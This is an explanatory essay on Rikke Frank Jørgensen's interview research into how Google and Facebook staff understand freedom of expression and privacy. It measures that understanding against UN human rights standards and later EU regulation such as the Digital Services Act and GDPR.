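# Rikke Frank Jørgensen on How Google and Facebook Talk About Human Rights

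## The study and the standards it measures the companies against

In 2015 and 2016 Rikke Frank Jørgensen, a senior researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, interviewed 21 current and former employees of Google and Facebook about freedom of expression and privacy. In *Rights Talk* (2019), a book chapter on the project, she reports that the employees saw governments as the threat to users' rights. They did not treat their own companies' rules on what users may post or collection of user data as human rights issues.

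Jørgensen came to the subject through policy work and activism as well as research. She worked on technology policy inside the Danish government and did advocacy through European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, according to her speaker page for a 2016 conference in Berlin, re:publica's *Rikke Frank Joergensen*. The page also lists her on the advisory boards of Privacy International, a London campaign group, and Ranking Digital Rights, a Washington project that scores companies on how they treat users' rights. She has since joined the Danish government's expert group on tech giants and the Danish Data Ethics Council, according to the Danish Institute for Human Rights' profile, *Rikke Frank Jørgensen*.

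### Why companies are a hard case for human rights law

Human rights treaties bind the states that join them, and companies cannot join. The most relevant one here is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), in which each state promises to respect the listed rights and to ensure them to everyone under its jurisdiction. No one can sue Facebook at the European Court of Human Rights over a deleted post, because that court hears complaints only against states.

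States do have a duty in such a case, though. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interprets it in *General comment No. 34* (2011) as requiring states to protect people from private persons or entities whose acts would impair their freedom of expression. The duty holds only as far as the right is "amenable to application between private persons or entities". Lawyers call this application between private parties the horizontal effect of human rights law, in contrast to the vertical relation between a state and an individual. Jørgensen explains in a separate chapter on the legal position, *Human Rights and Private Actors in the Online Domain* (2018), that states usually implement it through ordinary legislation such as labour law and data protection law.

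The two rights are protected differently under that arrangement. European data protection law puts duties on companies directly, so when Google lost a well-known Spanish case over its search results, the company itself had failed in a legal duty. Jørgensen found no equivalent for expression in 2018 in either Europe or the United States. The American constitutional guarantee of free speech restrains the government but leaves owners of private property largely free to set their own terms, and the internet, as she puts it, has no public streets. A 1990s statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, also shields online services from liability when they restrict what users post.

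The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are meant to cover some of this ground. They are a non-binding standard under which states must protect human rights and companies should respect them, and they explicitly create no new obligations in international law. Companies should avoid infringing people's rights through their own actions or failures to act, wherever they operate and whether or not national law requires it. They should also try to prevent harm that their business partners cause in connection with the companies' products. According to the official commentary, a company's efforts to promote human rights do not offset a failure to respect them elsewhere in its operations. This is especially relevant to Google and Facebook because, by that standard, resisting a government's demand for user data does not answer a complaint about the company's own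 use of the data.

To meet the standard, a company should carry out human rights due diligence. This means continually assessing how its own activities affect or could affect people's rights, acting on the findings to prevent harm, tracking whether the action worked and reporting the result. The assessment should cover risks to the people affected as well as to the company, include consulting those people, and come before major decisions such as a product launch or policy change. For example, a platform that wants to tighten its nudity rule would have to work out whose pictures would be removed (presumably breastfeeding mothers' and painters' as well as pornographers'). It would then consult some of those people, adjust the rule or its enforcement, and check whether the changes worked.

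The Guiding Principles are the main standard in Jørgensen's study, and her criticism depends on them. A company that ignored the effects of its own rules would not have violated treaty law. But Google and Facebook had both explicitly committed themselves to the Guiding Principles, so it seems fair to hold them to that text. It is harder to say what the text requires in detail. Jørgensen notes that its guidance on assessing human rights effects is general and does not cover how to adapt the process to a particular industry. This leaves considerable room for argument over what a platform that "respects" free expression would do differently in practice.

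### Freedom of expression and privacy as treaty rights

Article 19 of the Covenant defines freedom of expression as the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", in any medium and across borders. The right belongs to readers and listeners as well as speakers, and by the UN Human Rights Committee's reading it extends even to deeply offensive expression. A state may restrict it, but only if the restriction passes a test with several parts:

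- **Legality.** A law must provide for the restriction. The law has to be public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it may not give officials unfettered discretion.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve a purpose on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must be the least intrusive means that would achieve the aim, and must be in proportion to the interest it protects. The state has to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

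The Committee illustrates necessity with a ban on commercial advertising in one language that a state adopted to protect a community that spoke another. The aim might be acceptable, but the ban fails the necessity test if the state could have protected the community without restricting which language advertisers used.

In a 2018 chapter, Jørgensen imagines a state-owned Twitter, which would have to meet every part of the Covenant's test each time it removed a post. Twitter was a private company at the time, so it could remove the same post for breaching its community standards, the platform's own rules on what users may post, which can forbid lawful content. The Covenant's test would not apply, even though the user would lose the same post.

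Article 17 of the Covenant prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with anyone's privacy, family, home or correspondence, and gives everyone the right to the law's protection against it. Unlike the article on expression, it does not list permitted aims for restricting the right. The Committee has read Article 17 to cover stored data, and says people should be able to find out what personal data is held about them in automatic files, for what purposes, and which public authorities or private bodies control the files.

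Jørgensen also measures the companies' talk about privacy against data minimisation, the data protection principle that an organisation should collect only the personal data its stated purpose requires. This principle is part of European Union law but is not mentioned in the Covenant's text, so her standard for privacy is more European and more specific than her standard for expression.

### The advertising business model

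Google and Facebook offer their main services for free and earn money from advertisements targeted using data about their users. An advertiser chooses an audience, for example by age, gender, location or interests, and the company shows the advertisement to users who match. Both companies are keen to distinguish this from selling the data itself, as data brokers do.

The model gives each company a reason to want as many users, and as much information about them, as it can get. In *Negotiating boundaries*, a 2016 conference paper from the project, Jørgensen cites a remark by Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, that his company's products only become interesting as businesses at around a billion users. She also points out that users can turn off personalised advertisements, but can't escape the underlying exchange of data for service unless they stop using the service.

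The conference paper reports that Google led the US digital advertising market in 2015 with revenue of 32 billion dollars and a 37.4% share, followed by Facebook with 8 billion dollars and 13.2%. The two Google figures cannot both be right. The Pew Research Center's *Digital News Revenue Fact Sheet* (2016) put the whole market at 59.6 billion dollars, of which 37.4% is about 22 billion, so the 32 may be a slip for 22. Pew's total for the five largest companies, 38.5 billion, is also less than the 40 billion that the paper gives for Google and Facebook alone. Facebook's figures are consistent with Pew's market total. The research firm eMarketer, as reported by the trade publication Marketing Dive, estimated Google's share somewhat higher, at 40.1%, and Facebook's at the same 13.2%. On either estimate, the two companies took about half the market, which is what matters for the study.

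Earning money from personal data affects privacy more directly than it affects freedom of expression. A company that depends on this data has an interest in how much it may collect, and in her 2018 chapter Jørgensen doubts that such a company can be sufficiently critical of its own practice. For expression, she sees the business model as one indirect influence among several. Unclear liability rules can push a company to delete too much, governments press it to block content, and it also enforces its own standards.

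### How Jørgensen studied the companies

Jørgensen conducted 13 interviews at Google and 8 at Facebook, mainly in Europe and the United States. The interviews were semi-structured, so she brought a set of topics and let the conversation move among them. She wanted to know how staff understood human rights inside the company, how they applied that understanding to products and features, and what procedures the company had for enforcing it.

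Most of the interviewees were policy staff. At both companies, Jørgensen interviewed people responsible for public policy, privacy or human rights, including the companies' participation in the Global Network Initiative (GNI). The GNI is a body of companies, civil society groups, investors and academics that sets standards for handling government demands affecting expression and privacy. At Facebook she also interviewed staff from community operations, the teams that review posts users have reported, and at Google she interviewed staff who handled requests to remove content. She met with technical staff, and with researchers on education and user experience, only at Google. According to Jørgensen's conference abstract, *How platforms make sense of human rights*, two of the 21 interviews were with former employees.

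Jørgensen struggled to reach staff at Google and Facebook. Their contact details were hard to find, and the companies kept referring her to a single point of contact. She eventually reached people through personal contacts and persistence. The companies did not allow her to record conversations, which affects how far the quotations can be relied on. She visited Facebook's headquarters in Menlo Park, Google's in Mountain View, and both companies' international offices in Dublin. She also talked to people at policy events, including the global Internet Governance Forum in Brazil and a GNI meeting at Stanford.

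In the interviews, Jørgensen openly raised the criticisms that scholars and human rights activists had made of the companies, especially on privacy and data protection. This makes the results more telling, because if staff still did not describe data collection as a privacy problem, it was probably not because nobody had mentioned the idea.

Alongside the interviews, she studied the companies' terms of service and policies, and 20 public talks and testimonies by founders and senior staff. The conference abstract mentions only 10 talks and testimonies, so she seems to have added more later. She chose the talks for their relevance and found them on YouTube and in the Zuckerberg Files, a digital archive of Zuckerberg's public statements. Her publications identify interview quotations only by company and number, such as "Google interview #7", and sometimes the year, but they name the speakers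 of public talks. Readers can therefore check the public statements against the originals but have to rely on her for the interviews.

### Frames and codes

Jørgensen uses two ideas from sociology to read this material. The first is the frame, a fairly coherent set of meanings through which a person or organisation understands an issue and decides what counts as a problem. If a moderator takes down a user's holiday photograph as indecent, an employee who thinks of the nudity rule as a product guideline will treat the case as a customer complaint and ask whether the moderator applied the rule correctly. A colleague who thinks of the rule as a limit on expression will treat the same facts as a human rights issue and ask whether the company needed the rule in the first place.

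The other idea comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described organisations as systems of communication that keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. Each system sorts incoming information by its own code. Science sorts by true and false, the courts by legal and illegal, and a business by profit and loss.

Jørgensen's example is the code of conduct on illegal hate speech that the European Commission agreed with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube (a Google company) in May 2016. The governments behind it wanted illegal posts removed, which depends on whether a post is legal. The companies undertook to check reported posts against their own community standards and, only "where necessary", against national law. In her analysis, a company writes such standards to keep users safe so that more of them stay and the company earns more. A decision that ideally belongs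 to a court has then moved into a system that sorts by profit and loss. The division between law and business is less clean than the theory suggests, since she herself describes the standards as legally inspired but commercially defined. Still, the theory helps explain how a company can take a legal problem seriously and yet turn it into a business one.

### The publications

Most of the findings appear in two journal articles and a book chapter. Jørgensen's *What Platforms Mean When They Talk About Human Rights* (2017), in *Policy & Internet*, examines how staff talk about the two rights, where they see threats and what role they think their company has in protecting users. It also describes a tension between staff presenting the platforms as places where people exercise rights and take part in public life, and the companies keeping the freedom to set and enforce their own rules.

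The second article, *Framing Human Rights*, appeared online the same year in *Information, Communication & Society*. In it, Jørgensen adds a possible origin for the frame. She finds that the companies' view of human rights resembles the United States' online freedom agenda, a foreign policy outlook that celebrates the internet's liberating power and treats human rights mainly as safeguards against repressive governments.

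*Rights Talk* came out two years later in *Human Rights in the Age of Platforms* (2019), an open-access book that Jørgensen edited. She organises the chapter around three stories that the companies tell: that they protect users from governments, that they help governments to remove illegal content, and that privacy means user control, the ability to adjust settings that mainly govern what other users can see. The chapter adds newer evidence, including the 2017 and 2018 results of the Ranking Digital Rights index. Jørgensen also discusses whether such companies are better understood as platforms, a word that suggests neutral ground in a free market, or as infrastructure, like railways and telephone networks, which people expect governments to regulate. All three publications draw on the same 21 interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

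## Freedom of expression as protection from governments

Staff at Google and Facebook gave Jørgensen similar accounts of freedom of expression. In these accounts, the company promotes free expression by offering services that let people speak and find information, and protects it by defending users when governments try to interfere.

The interviewees took some pride in defending freedom of expression. "Censorship is against everything Facebook stands for," a Facebook employee said, and a Google employee in *Negotiating boundaries* called freedom of expression "part of our founding DNA". The Facebook employee also thought the service gave ordinary people a way to be heard, when previously only powerful people could get a newspaper's attention.

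When Jørgensen asked about threats to human rights in connection with the services, every respondent named governments. They talked about officials who block or shut down a service, demand user data or try to gain more control over the platform. None said that a company's own practices, such as enforcing its terms of service, might harm users' rights. "In relation to human rights, we mostly focus on minimizing harm from governments," a Google employee told her.

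One Facebook employee accepted that removals affect how much people can say, but added that "we don't consider ourselves to be deciding on freedom of expression". The employee said the decisions were about "a specific product" and that Facebook was removing hate and pornography rather than political speech.

Political speech is hard to separate from other speech in this way. In September 2016, the year after that interview, Facebook deleted posts containing a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack, including one by Norway's prime minister. The reviewers had applied a nudity rule, but the people posting the picture were making a political point. Facebook reversed the decision after an outcry.

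The same employee said that "Takedown is not really a user concern", but *Negotiating boundaries* cites a survey in which some users reported it as one. The project Onlinecensorship.org collected 161 user reports of removals on social media between November 2015 and March 2016, 127 of them about Facebook, and found a lack of transparency about the decisions and the ways to appeal. Users volunteered these reports, so the survey can't show how common the concern was, but it does show that the concern existed while Jørgensen was doing her interviews.

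### The American internet freedom agenda

Jørgensen compares the companies' view to the online freedom agenda that Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, set out in a speech in January 2010. Google had said shortly before the speech that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. Clinton urged American companies to resist foreign governments' demands for censorship. In this view, the company brings free speech to a country and the government there threatens it. What the company removes on its own initiative hardly comes up.

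According to Jørgensen, the companies' policy discussions in Washington and Brussels were mostly about how they could support this agenda. That makes the comparison plausible, but staff could instead have got their view from American constitutional law, since lawyers trained in it look for a government actor before they see a free speech problem.

The view also has defenders outside the companies. In 2012 Jeffrey Rosen, an American legal commentator, described these companies as more powerful than any king over online speech. Four years later he said that if someone had to make the decisions, he would rather it were Monika Bickert of Facebook and Juniper Downs of YouTube than "a government, like Europe" or an international body led by China and Russia. His preference has some merit, because a government can imprison a speaker and the most a company can do is close the account. That is a reason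 to worry more about governments, but companies also need scrutiny, and the UN Guiding Principles cover their conduct whatever governments do.

### Two ways to remove the same post

Suppose a Facebook user posts a cartoon of a government minister as a pig, and the ministry asks the company to remove it. Staff check whether the request comes from a legitimate public authority, has a valid legal basis and is proportionate. They should reject it if the only reason given is that the minister is offended. If they approve it, the company removes the cartoon and includes the request in its regular transparency report on government demands. Richard Allan, then a senior policy executive at Facebook, said in 2013 that such requests had to be lawful and consistent with international human rights standards.

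Suppose instead that another user reports the cartoon. A reviewer compares it with the community standards and may decide that it is harassment. Nobody has to ask whether a law prohibits the cartoon or whether removing it is necessary to protect anyone. According to *Negotiating boundaries*, staff used human rights standards as a benchmark only for government requests. When they talked about the community standards, they weighed free expression against safety, disorder and what the community expected. The company could therefore remove the cartoon after a user's complaint even if it had refused the minister's request.

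A Google interviewee said the company bans bomb-making material even though it is protected speech in the United States. Most people would probably support that rule, but Jørgensen is more worried about unpopular speech. She compares users who report posts to a "neighbourhood watch", and argues that the wish to keep a community happy conflicts with a right that exists especially to protect controversial expression.

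User reports were also far more numerous. Bickert said in 2016 that Facebook received more than a million a day. Google reported removing 92 million YouTube videos in 2015 for violating its terms of service, or about 250,000 a day. Jørgensen concludes that government requests account for only a small minority of removed content, but she does not compare these figures with a count of government removals. The figures are also hard to interpret because several reports can concern one post, many reports lead to no removal, and presumably a good share of the deleted videos was spam. Still, if only one in a hundred of those videos was something a person seriously wanted to say, 920,000 such videos were removed in a year.

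The community standards also affect more than the posts that are removed. A ministry typically asks for particular posts to be taken down, while the standards apply to everyone on the service, including people who decide not to post because they know the rules.

The GNI's standards reflect the same division. Google helped found the organisation in 2008, and Facebook joined in 2013. As Jørgensen describes them, the standards set benchmarks for how companies should resist illegitimate government requests, but not for other business practices. In the cartoon example, a GNI assessor would have a reason to look at how Facebook handled the ministry's letter but not at how it defined harassment. An organisation can reasonably specialise in one problem, but the GNI was also the main industry initiative on these rights, so a company could meet its standards without anyone examining most of the company's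 decisions about speech.

### The European hate speech code

Governments can also get posts removed without ordering it. Jørgensen and Akhtar (2020) write in *Tech Giants, Freedom of Expression and Privacy* that a state that orders the removal of a particular post must make sure the order respects freedom of expression. They find the state's responsibility less clear when a law imposes a general duty to take down illegal content, and less clear still when a government acts informally, through a request or a voluntary agreement. They doubt that such agreements meet the human rights requirement of a clear legal basis.

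The 2016 code of conduct on hate speech was a voluntary agreement of this kind. The companies promised to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the posts or block access to them where necessary. The code defined illegal hate speech as public incitement to violence or hatred against a group or its members because of race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin.

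Under the code, reviewers checked a post against the company's own rules first and considered national law only if the post complied. National law could therefore lead to more removals but couldn't keep up a post that broke the company's rules. A harsh remark about a religion may be lawful in Denmark and still be removed under a code whose stated purpose is to fight illegal speech.

Jørgensen objects that governments have thereby approved a process in which companies, rather than courts, decide what to delete. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network through which she has done advocacy, likewise pointed out that the companies need not check whether the content they delete is illegal. Company staff found the code largely uncontroversial and described it as a continuation of existing work. They said that services covering many jurisdictions could not base their standards on each country's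 law.

There is a reasonable case for the code. Věra Jourová, then the European Commission's justice commissioner, defended it as part of a duty to protect people from incitement to hatred and violence online. Jørgensen and Akhtar themselves accept that illegal content needs a quick reaction, before people share it further. In 2013, well before the code existed, Allan made the more practical argument that it was unrealistic to expect "the kind of heavyweight process you get in the judiciary" for every dispute on a service like Facebook.

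The volume of reports supports his argument. If one in a hundred of Facebook's million daily reports went to court, judges would receive 10,000 new cases a day from a single company. Courts therefore can't make the first decision in every case, but a company could still tell users why it removed their post and let them object, as the Danish Institute for Human Rights has recommended. Courts could then hear the hardest cases. Jørgensen and Akhtar add that a state that leaves judgements about legality to companies should at least supervise them.

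Courts and companies can also divide the work. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* that a state can require Facebook to remove content equivalent to content already declared illegal, provided that Facebook does not have to make an independent assessment. The company then applies a court's single decision to many posts. This works well for copies, but most of the disagreement is about new posts.

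It is also unclear how well the code met its own goals. The Commission tested it for about six weeks a year by having civil society groups report hate speech and record the companies' responses. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, surveyed the groups about whether the results represented the platforms' usual behaviour. They gave an average rating of 2.70 out of 5 in 2019 and 2.74 in 2022. Many suspected that the companies worked harder during the test, since the Commission told the companies roughly when it would happen. A Commission official conceded that companies probably knew about the monitoring but denied that this affected the results. The test was also limited for Jørgensen's purposes because the groups reported only what they considered hate speech, so it could not measure how many lawful posts the companies wrongly removed.

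### What European law requires by 2026

The code began as a voluntary agreement, and in January 2025 a revised version became part of the framework of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The European Commission explained in *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025) that following the code may count as an appropriate way for the largest platforms to reduce risk under the DSA. Those platforms must also have their compliance with the code independently audited every year.

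The first test of the revised code ran from early November to mid-December 2025. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube reviewed most reports within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). The stated aim was now for platforms to act on posts they considered illegal hate speech, which gives legality more weight than the 2016 wording did. Every tested platform except X regarded a significant share of the cases as disputed or mistaken. Many of the mistakes seem to have been reports that the groups sent through the wrong channel.

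*ME 2026*, a report by INACH, the network of anti-hate groups that coordinated the test, covers more than 2,000 cases. It finds that TikTok and Facebook removed a relatively high share of the content users reported, while YouTube and Instagram removed a much lower share. A low removal rate could mean that a platform ignores hate speech or that it protects lawful posts. It is hard to tell which without an independent ruling on the disputed cases, so Jørgensen's question about who decides remains open.

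The wider Act more directly addresses her 2019 complaint that the companies' effect on expression had stayed outside state regulation. Under Article 14, a platform enforcing its own terms must now have due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. An employee in Dublin can still call the nudity rule a product decision, but enforcing it in the EU now also raises a legal question about users' rights. Platforms must give reasons for removing a post, and users can challenge the decision through an internal complaints system. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights every year and take steps to reduce them.

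Putting this into practice has been slow. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had made it too hard to report illegal content and challenge removals. On 30 November 2026, it made promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its announcement *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Users who appeal will be able to explain their case in writing and attach up to three files.

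Meta will also separate reports of illegal content from reports of breaches of its own terms. This may matter more than the number of clicks, because a person complaining about the pig cartoon will have to choose between alleging a crime and alleging a breach of Meta's terms. Some problems with appeals remain. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (roughly, "Meta makes superficial improvements"), includes unjustified account suspensions among them.

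The Commission has also started to enforce the duty to assess risks. In December 2026 it provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If it confirms this finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The case shows that officials do not simply accept a company's own assessment. But it concerns fraud, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a platform that underestimated the harm its rules do to lawful speech.

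### Neutral platform or infrastructure

Staff probably found it easier to see the rules as product decisions because they saw the product as neutral. Jørgensen found that they generally described the services as platforms for other people's communication and the algorithms as neutral tools. In 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said of its search results, "We try very hard not to have biases". After the 2016 American presidential election, Zuckerberg answered complaints about false news by saying that Facebook did not want to become "arbiters of truth".

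A company can be neutral between political opinions and still influence what people read and say. Google has to put one search result above another, and its engineers choose the criteria. Facebook's nudity rule determines which pictures people may post, even if the company applies it equally to the left and the right. Schmidt's remark may have been a fair account of what Google was trying to do, but it does not support the stronger claim that Google has no such influence.

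Allan offered a more careful description in 2013, when he said Facebook should remain "a neutral public space, albeit a public space that's privately managed". The difficulty is the private management, because a shopping centre's owner can remove a speaker under house rules, whereas police need a legal ground to remove one from a town square. Allan wanted people to see Facebook as having the public importance of a town square, but its managers kept the powers of a shopping centre's owner.

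Jørgensen prefers to ask whether these services have become infrastructure, which people depend on and notice mainly when it fails. Staff instead treated users as customers who could go elsewhere if dissatisfied, stressing that they could leave at any time and take their data with them. Jørgensen cites a reply by the media scholars Mike Ananny and Tarleton Gillespie, who point out that people have spent years building profiles and relationships that exist nowhere else. Downloading photographs from Facebook does not move a user's friends to another service.

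This seems right about what users lose by leaving, but it does not settle what regulation should look like. A telephone company traditionally has to connect calls whatever the callers say. If Facebook had to do the same, it could not remove the cartoon, but it could not enforce its harassment rule either, and few supporters of the European code would want that. The DSA takes a middle course by letting large platforms keep their own rules but requiring them to justify how they use them.

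Company leaders have again described governments as a threat to free expression. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its third-party fact-checking programme and simplify its content policies. He said he would work with President Trump to resist foreign governments that pressed American companies to censor more. In September 2025, Google's lawyers told a US House committee that Biden administration officials had pressed the company over pandemic content that did not break its rules. They called such pressure unacceptable.

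Zuckerberg also said that his company's moderation had removed too much harmless speech, and that this was a problem for free expression. Jørgensen did not hear this from staff in 2015 and 2016. His solution was to rewrite the rules. That April, the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 to hear appeals against its content decisions, criticised the changes as hasty. It said Meta had not made public what human rights due diligence, if any, it had done beforehand.

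## Privacy as user control

Jørgensen found it remarkable how much staff at Google and Facebook emphasised privacy, though they meant something fairly narrow by it. They acknowledged that the many European legal cases had made it more important to get privacy right, and a Facebook employee described "a very conscious decision to take privacy more seriously".

### Three meanings of privacy

Suppose a Facebook user visits a fertility clinic and her phone sends Facebook her location. She may want to keep the visit from her colleagues, and her settings let her choose which other users see what she posts. She may also worry that the police could get the location record from Facebook, or she may object to Facebook having it at all.

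The interviewees talked about control over what other users see and about protection from governments. None of them connected privacy with limits on what their own company collected, as data minimisation would require. A Google employee said the leadership's mantra was to provide "a solution of choice". When Jørgensen asked for examples, staff pointed to tools such as Facebook's Privacy Checkup and Google's Incognito Mode and Privacy Dashboard.

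Staff saw a privacy problem when someone outside the company demanded the data. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, said in 2015 that he did not think a democracy functions when its government collects data without at least saying what it is doing. Richard Allan of Facebook said in 2014 that giving data to Facebook was completely different from giving it to the government, because the government has a different kind of power over people. That difference is real, but the police can demand the clinic record only because Facebook kept it. A company that wants to protect its users from governments therefore has a good reason to store less.

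The broader worry was already known at the time. In March 2016 Joseph Cannataci, the UN's first Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, warned that companies could combine people's searches, messages and purchases into very accurate profiles. Facebook had itself commissioned a report on the personal data economy in 2015. According to *Negotiating boundaries*, that report listed concerns including the lack of a reasonable way to consent and unaccountable concentrations of data power.

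### Reviews, training and government requests

Both companies deserve some credit for their internal privacy controls. Neither released a new or revised product without privacy clearance. Keith Enright of Google said in 2015 that the technical lead on any new product or feature had to complete a "privacy design document" on how it would collect, process, share, use and delete information. Facebook gave every new employee privacy training.

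Staff also checked government demands for user data, much as they did demands to remove posts. Enright said Google wanted governments to use "the front door", meaning transparent and accountable legal processes, and had no intention of giving them information any other way. Ranking Digital Rights judged Facebook's reporting on such demands fairly strong in 2018.

These controls protect people. A review before launch can catch a feature that would show someone's contacts to strangers, and a lawyer who rejects a baseless police request may keep a user out of prison. The design document could also lead engineers to collect less data, since they have to write down what they will collect and delete. But the interviewees did not describe privacy in terms of collecting less data, and few of them were willing to discuss whether the business model could harm privacy.

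### What the settings change

When a Facebook user restricts her posts to friends and turns off personalised advertisements, strangers can no longer read the posts, and Facebook stops choosing advertisements to match her interests. But Facebook still has the posts, and she still sees advertisements.

Under the data policy that Jørgensen studied, Facebook could also collect information from the user's devices, including her location from GPS, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi signals. It could get more from her friends and from other companies' apps and websites. Google's policy was similar and covered device details, activity logs, location and cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a browser. In Jørgensen's account, the user's choices affected who saw her posts and which advertisements she saw, but did not stop the collection. Her control over what other users saw was also incomplete, because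 a friend with looser settings could expose her by tagging her.

Jørgensen therefore concludes that users could escape the model only by leaving. This seems right for Facebook but a little too strong for Google. In its 2018 index, Ranking Digital Rights called Facebook's disclosure of options for controlling the collection of user information especially poor. The same index found that Google had become clearer about how users could control its collection of some information, including their location, search history and browsing. A Google user could therefore reduce part of the collection without leaving.

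### How the companies defended the model

When Jørgensen raised the conflict between the business model and privacy, one common answer was that advertising pays for a service everyone can use. Zuckerberg said in 2014 that a company can't connect everyone in the world if it charges for its service. Page said Google could offer someone in Africa the same product the American president gets. This is a serious argument, because a monthly fee that hardly matters in Copenhagen would keep many people elsewhere off Facebook. But it justifies advertising in general and does little to settle how much data the advertising should use. Newspapers long sold advertisements while knowing very little about individual readers. Facebook would presumably earn less that way, so anyone making this argument also needs to explain how much revenue a free service requires.

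Executives also argued that data makes the service better. David Drummond, then Google's chief lawyer, said in 2010 that Google could deliver much better services to people who were willing to let it know more about them. This is often true, since a map app needs someone's location to give directions. But if Google also wants to keep the route for a year and use it to choose advertisements, data minimisation requires it to justify that use as well. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, told investors in 2014 that the company's targeting by age and gender was 45% more accurate than the industry average. That accuracy mainly benefits advertisers. Users gain from it only if they would rather see better-targeted advertisements.

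Staff relied most on the argument that users are in control. A Facebook employee saw no conflict between the business model and privacy as long as individual users had control, and a Google employee found much of the privacy debate "paternalizing" because "people share what they want to share". This argument works better for a holiday photograph, which someone decides to post, than for Bluetooth signals, which most people probably don't know they are sending. The Google employee could reply that users agreed to the privacy policy, but that reply depends on the policy being clear. *Negotiating boundaries* cites researchers who rated Facebook's policies from 2005 to 2015 and found that transparency and accountability had declined.

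The companies' distinction between selling targeted advertising and selling data matters, because every extra copy of the data is another chance for someone to misuse it. A running shop that pays Facebook to reach women in Aarhus never gets a list of their names. The distinction does not help the woman at the clinic, though, because she objects to Facebook having the record. Data can also get out without Facebook selling it. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users from an app developer.

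Amnesty International criticised the companies' whole business model in a November 2019 report, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook & Google’s surveillance poses unprecedented danger to human rights* (2019). Amnesty argued that people give up intimate personal data to use the services, and that the companies analyse this data to group people and predict things about them. It said this surveillance had undermined "the very essence of the right to privacy" and also threatened freedom of expression, freedom of thought and equality. Facebook disagreed, replying that its business model allows it to offer a service where people can exercise rights such as freedom of expression and assembly. Google told Amnesty that it conducted human rights due diligence across its business.

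Facebook's reply restates the free-service defence in the language of rights. That does not satisfy the UN Guiding Principles, which still required Facebook to show that its data collection itself respected privacy. Google's reply is more relevant, but a year earlier Ranking Digital Rights had found no evidence that Google assessed the risks of enforcing its own terms of service. Amnesty's claim is also very strong, and it would be easier to show that the companies collect more data than their services need, which is closer to Jørgensen's criticism.

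### Thirteen privacy complaints

In *Right to Privacy Meets Online Platforms* (2017), Jørgensen and Desai studied 13 American and European complaints against Google and Facebook from 2011 to 2016. One American case concerned Google Buzz, a social network that could reveal whom a person emailed most. In Europe, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems sued Facebook's Irish subsidiary over its handling of user data.

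The United States treats online privacy largely as a matter of consumer protection, while European law treats data protection as a right. Jørgensen and Desai nevertheless found similar concerns under both systems, mainly that users did not know what happened to their data and had not properly consented. Both systems presume that informed users can decide not to use the service. Jørgensen and Desai object that this offers little protection when the platform has so much more power than the user and few people, if any, read the privacy policies.

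Avoiding Google's services may not stop it from collecting a person's data either. In a decision on Google that they discuss, the French data protection authority described "passive users", who used no Google service but visited websites where Google sold advertising space. Google collected their IP addresses, the sites they visited and the identifiers in their cookies. Someone who closed her Google account would have become a passive user as soon as she visited such a site.

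Jørgensen and Desai conclude that neither American nor European rules challenged the business model, including its incentive to collect as much data as possible. Thirteen complaints can't show how common each problem was. People also tend to complain about things the law recognises, which may partly explain why so many cases depended on consent.

The conclusion depends more on the rules themselves, and it was already slightly harsh on Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, limits data processing to what is necessary for the company's purpose. The weakness was that the company states the purpose. If Facebook's purpose is to personalise advertisements, it can argue that almost anything it learns about a person is necessary.

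### Consent or pay

European courts and lawmakers have since made that argument harder to make. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a company like Meta may not use personal data for personalised advertising without limits on the amount, type and time, according to BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026). BEUC is an umbrella group for European consumer organisations that has campaigned and filed complaints against Meta. The ruling concerns data minimisation, the part of privacy that Jørgensen's interviewees left out.

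The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the most powerful platforms, also requires Meta to get consent that meets the GDPR's standard before it uses personal data from third parties for advertising. Users who refuse must get a less personalised but equivalent service. A platform therefore can't tell them to accept the data use or leave, the presumption Jørgensen and Desai criticised.

In November 2023, Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users in the EU either to accept its full data processing or to pay a monthly subscription for a version without advertisements. Critics called this "consent or pay". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, responded with an opinion in April 2024. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2024) explains in *'Consent or Pay' and the Future of Privacy* that the Board considered consent valid only if users have a real choice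 and refusing has no significant negative consequences. The Board said large platforms should consider also offering a free version without behavioural advertising, which is based on tracking what people do, but it did not ban the model outright.

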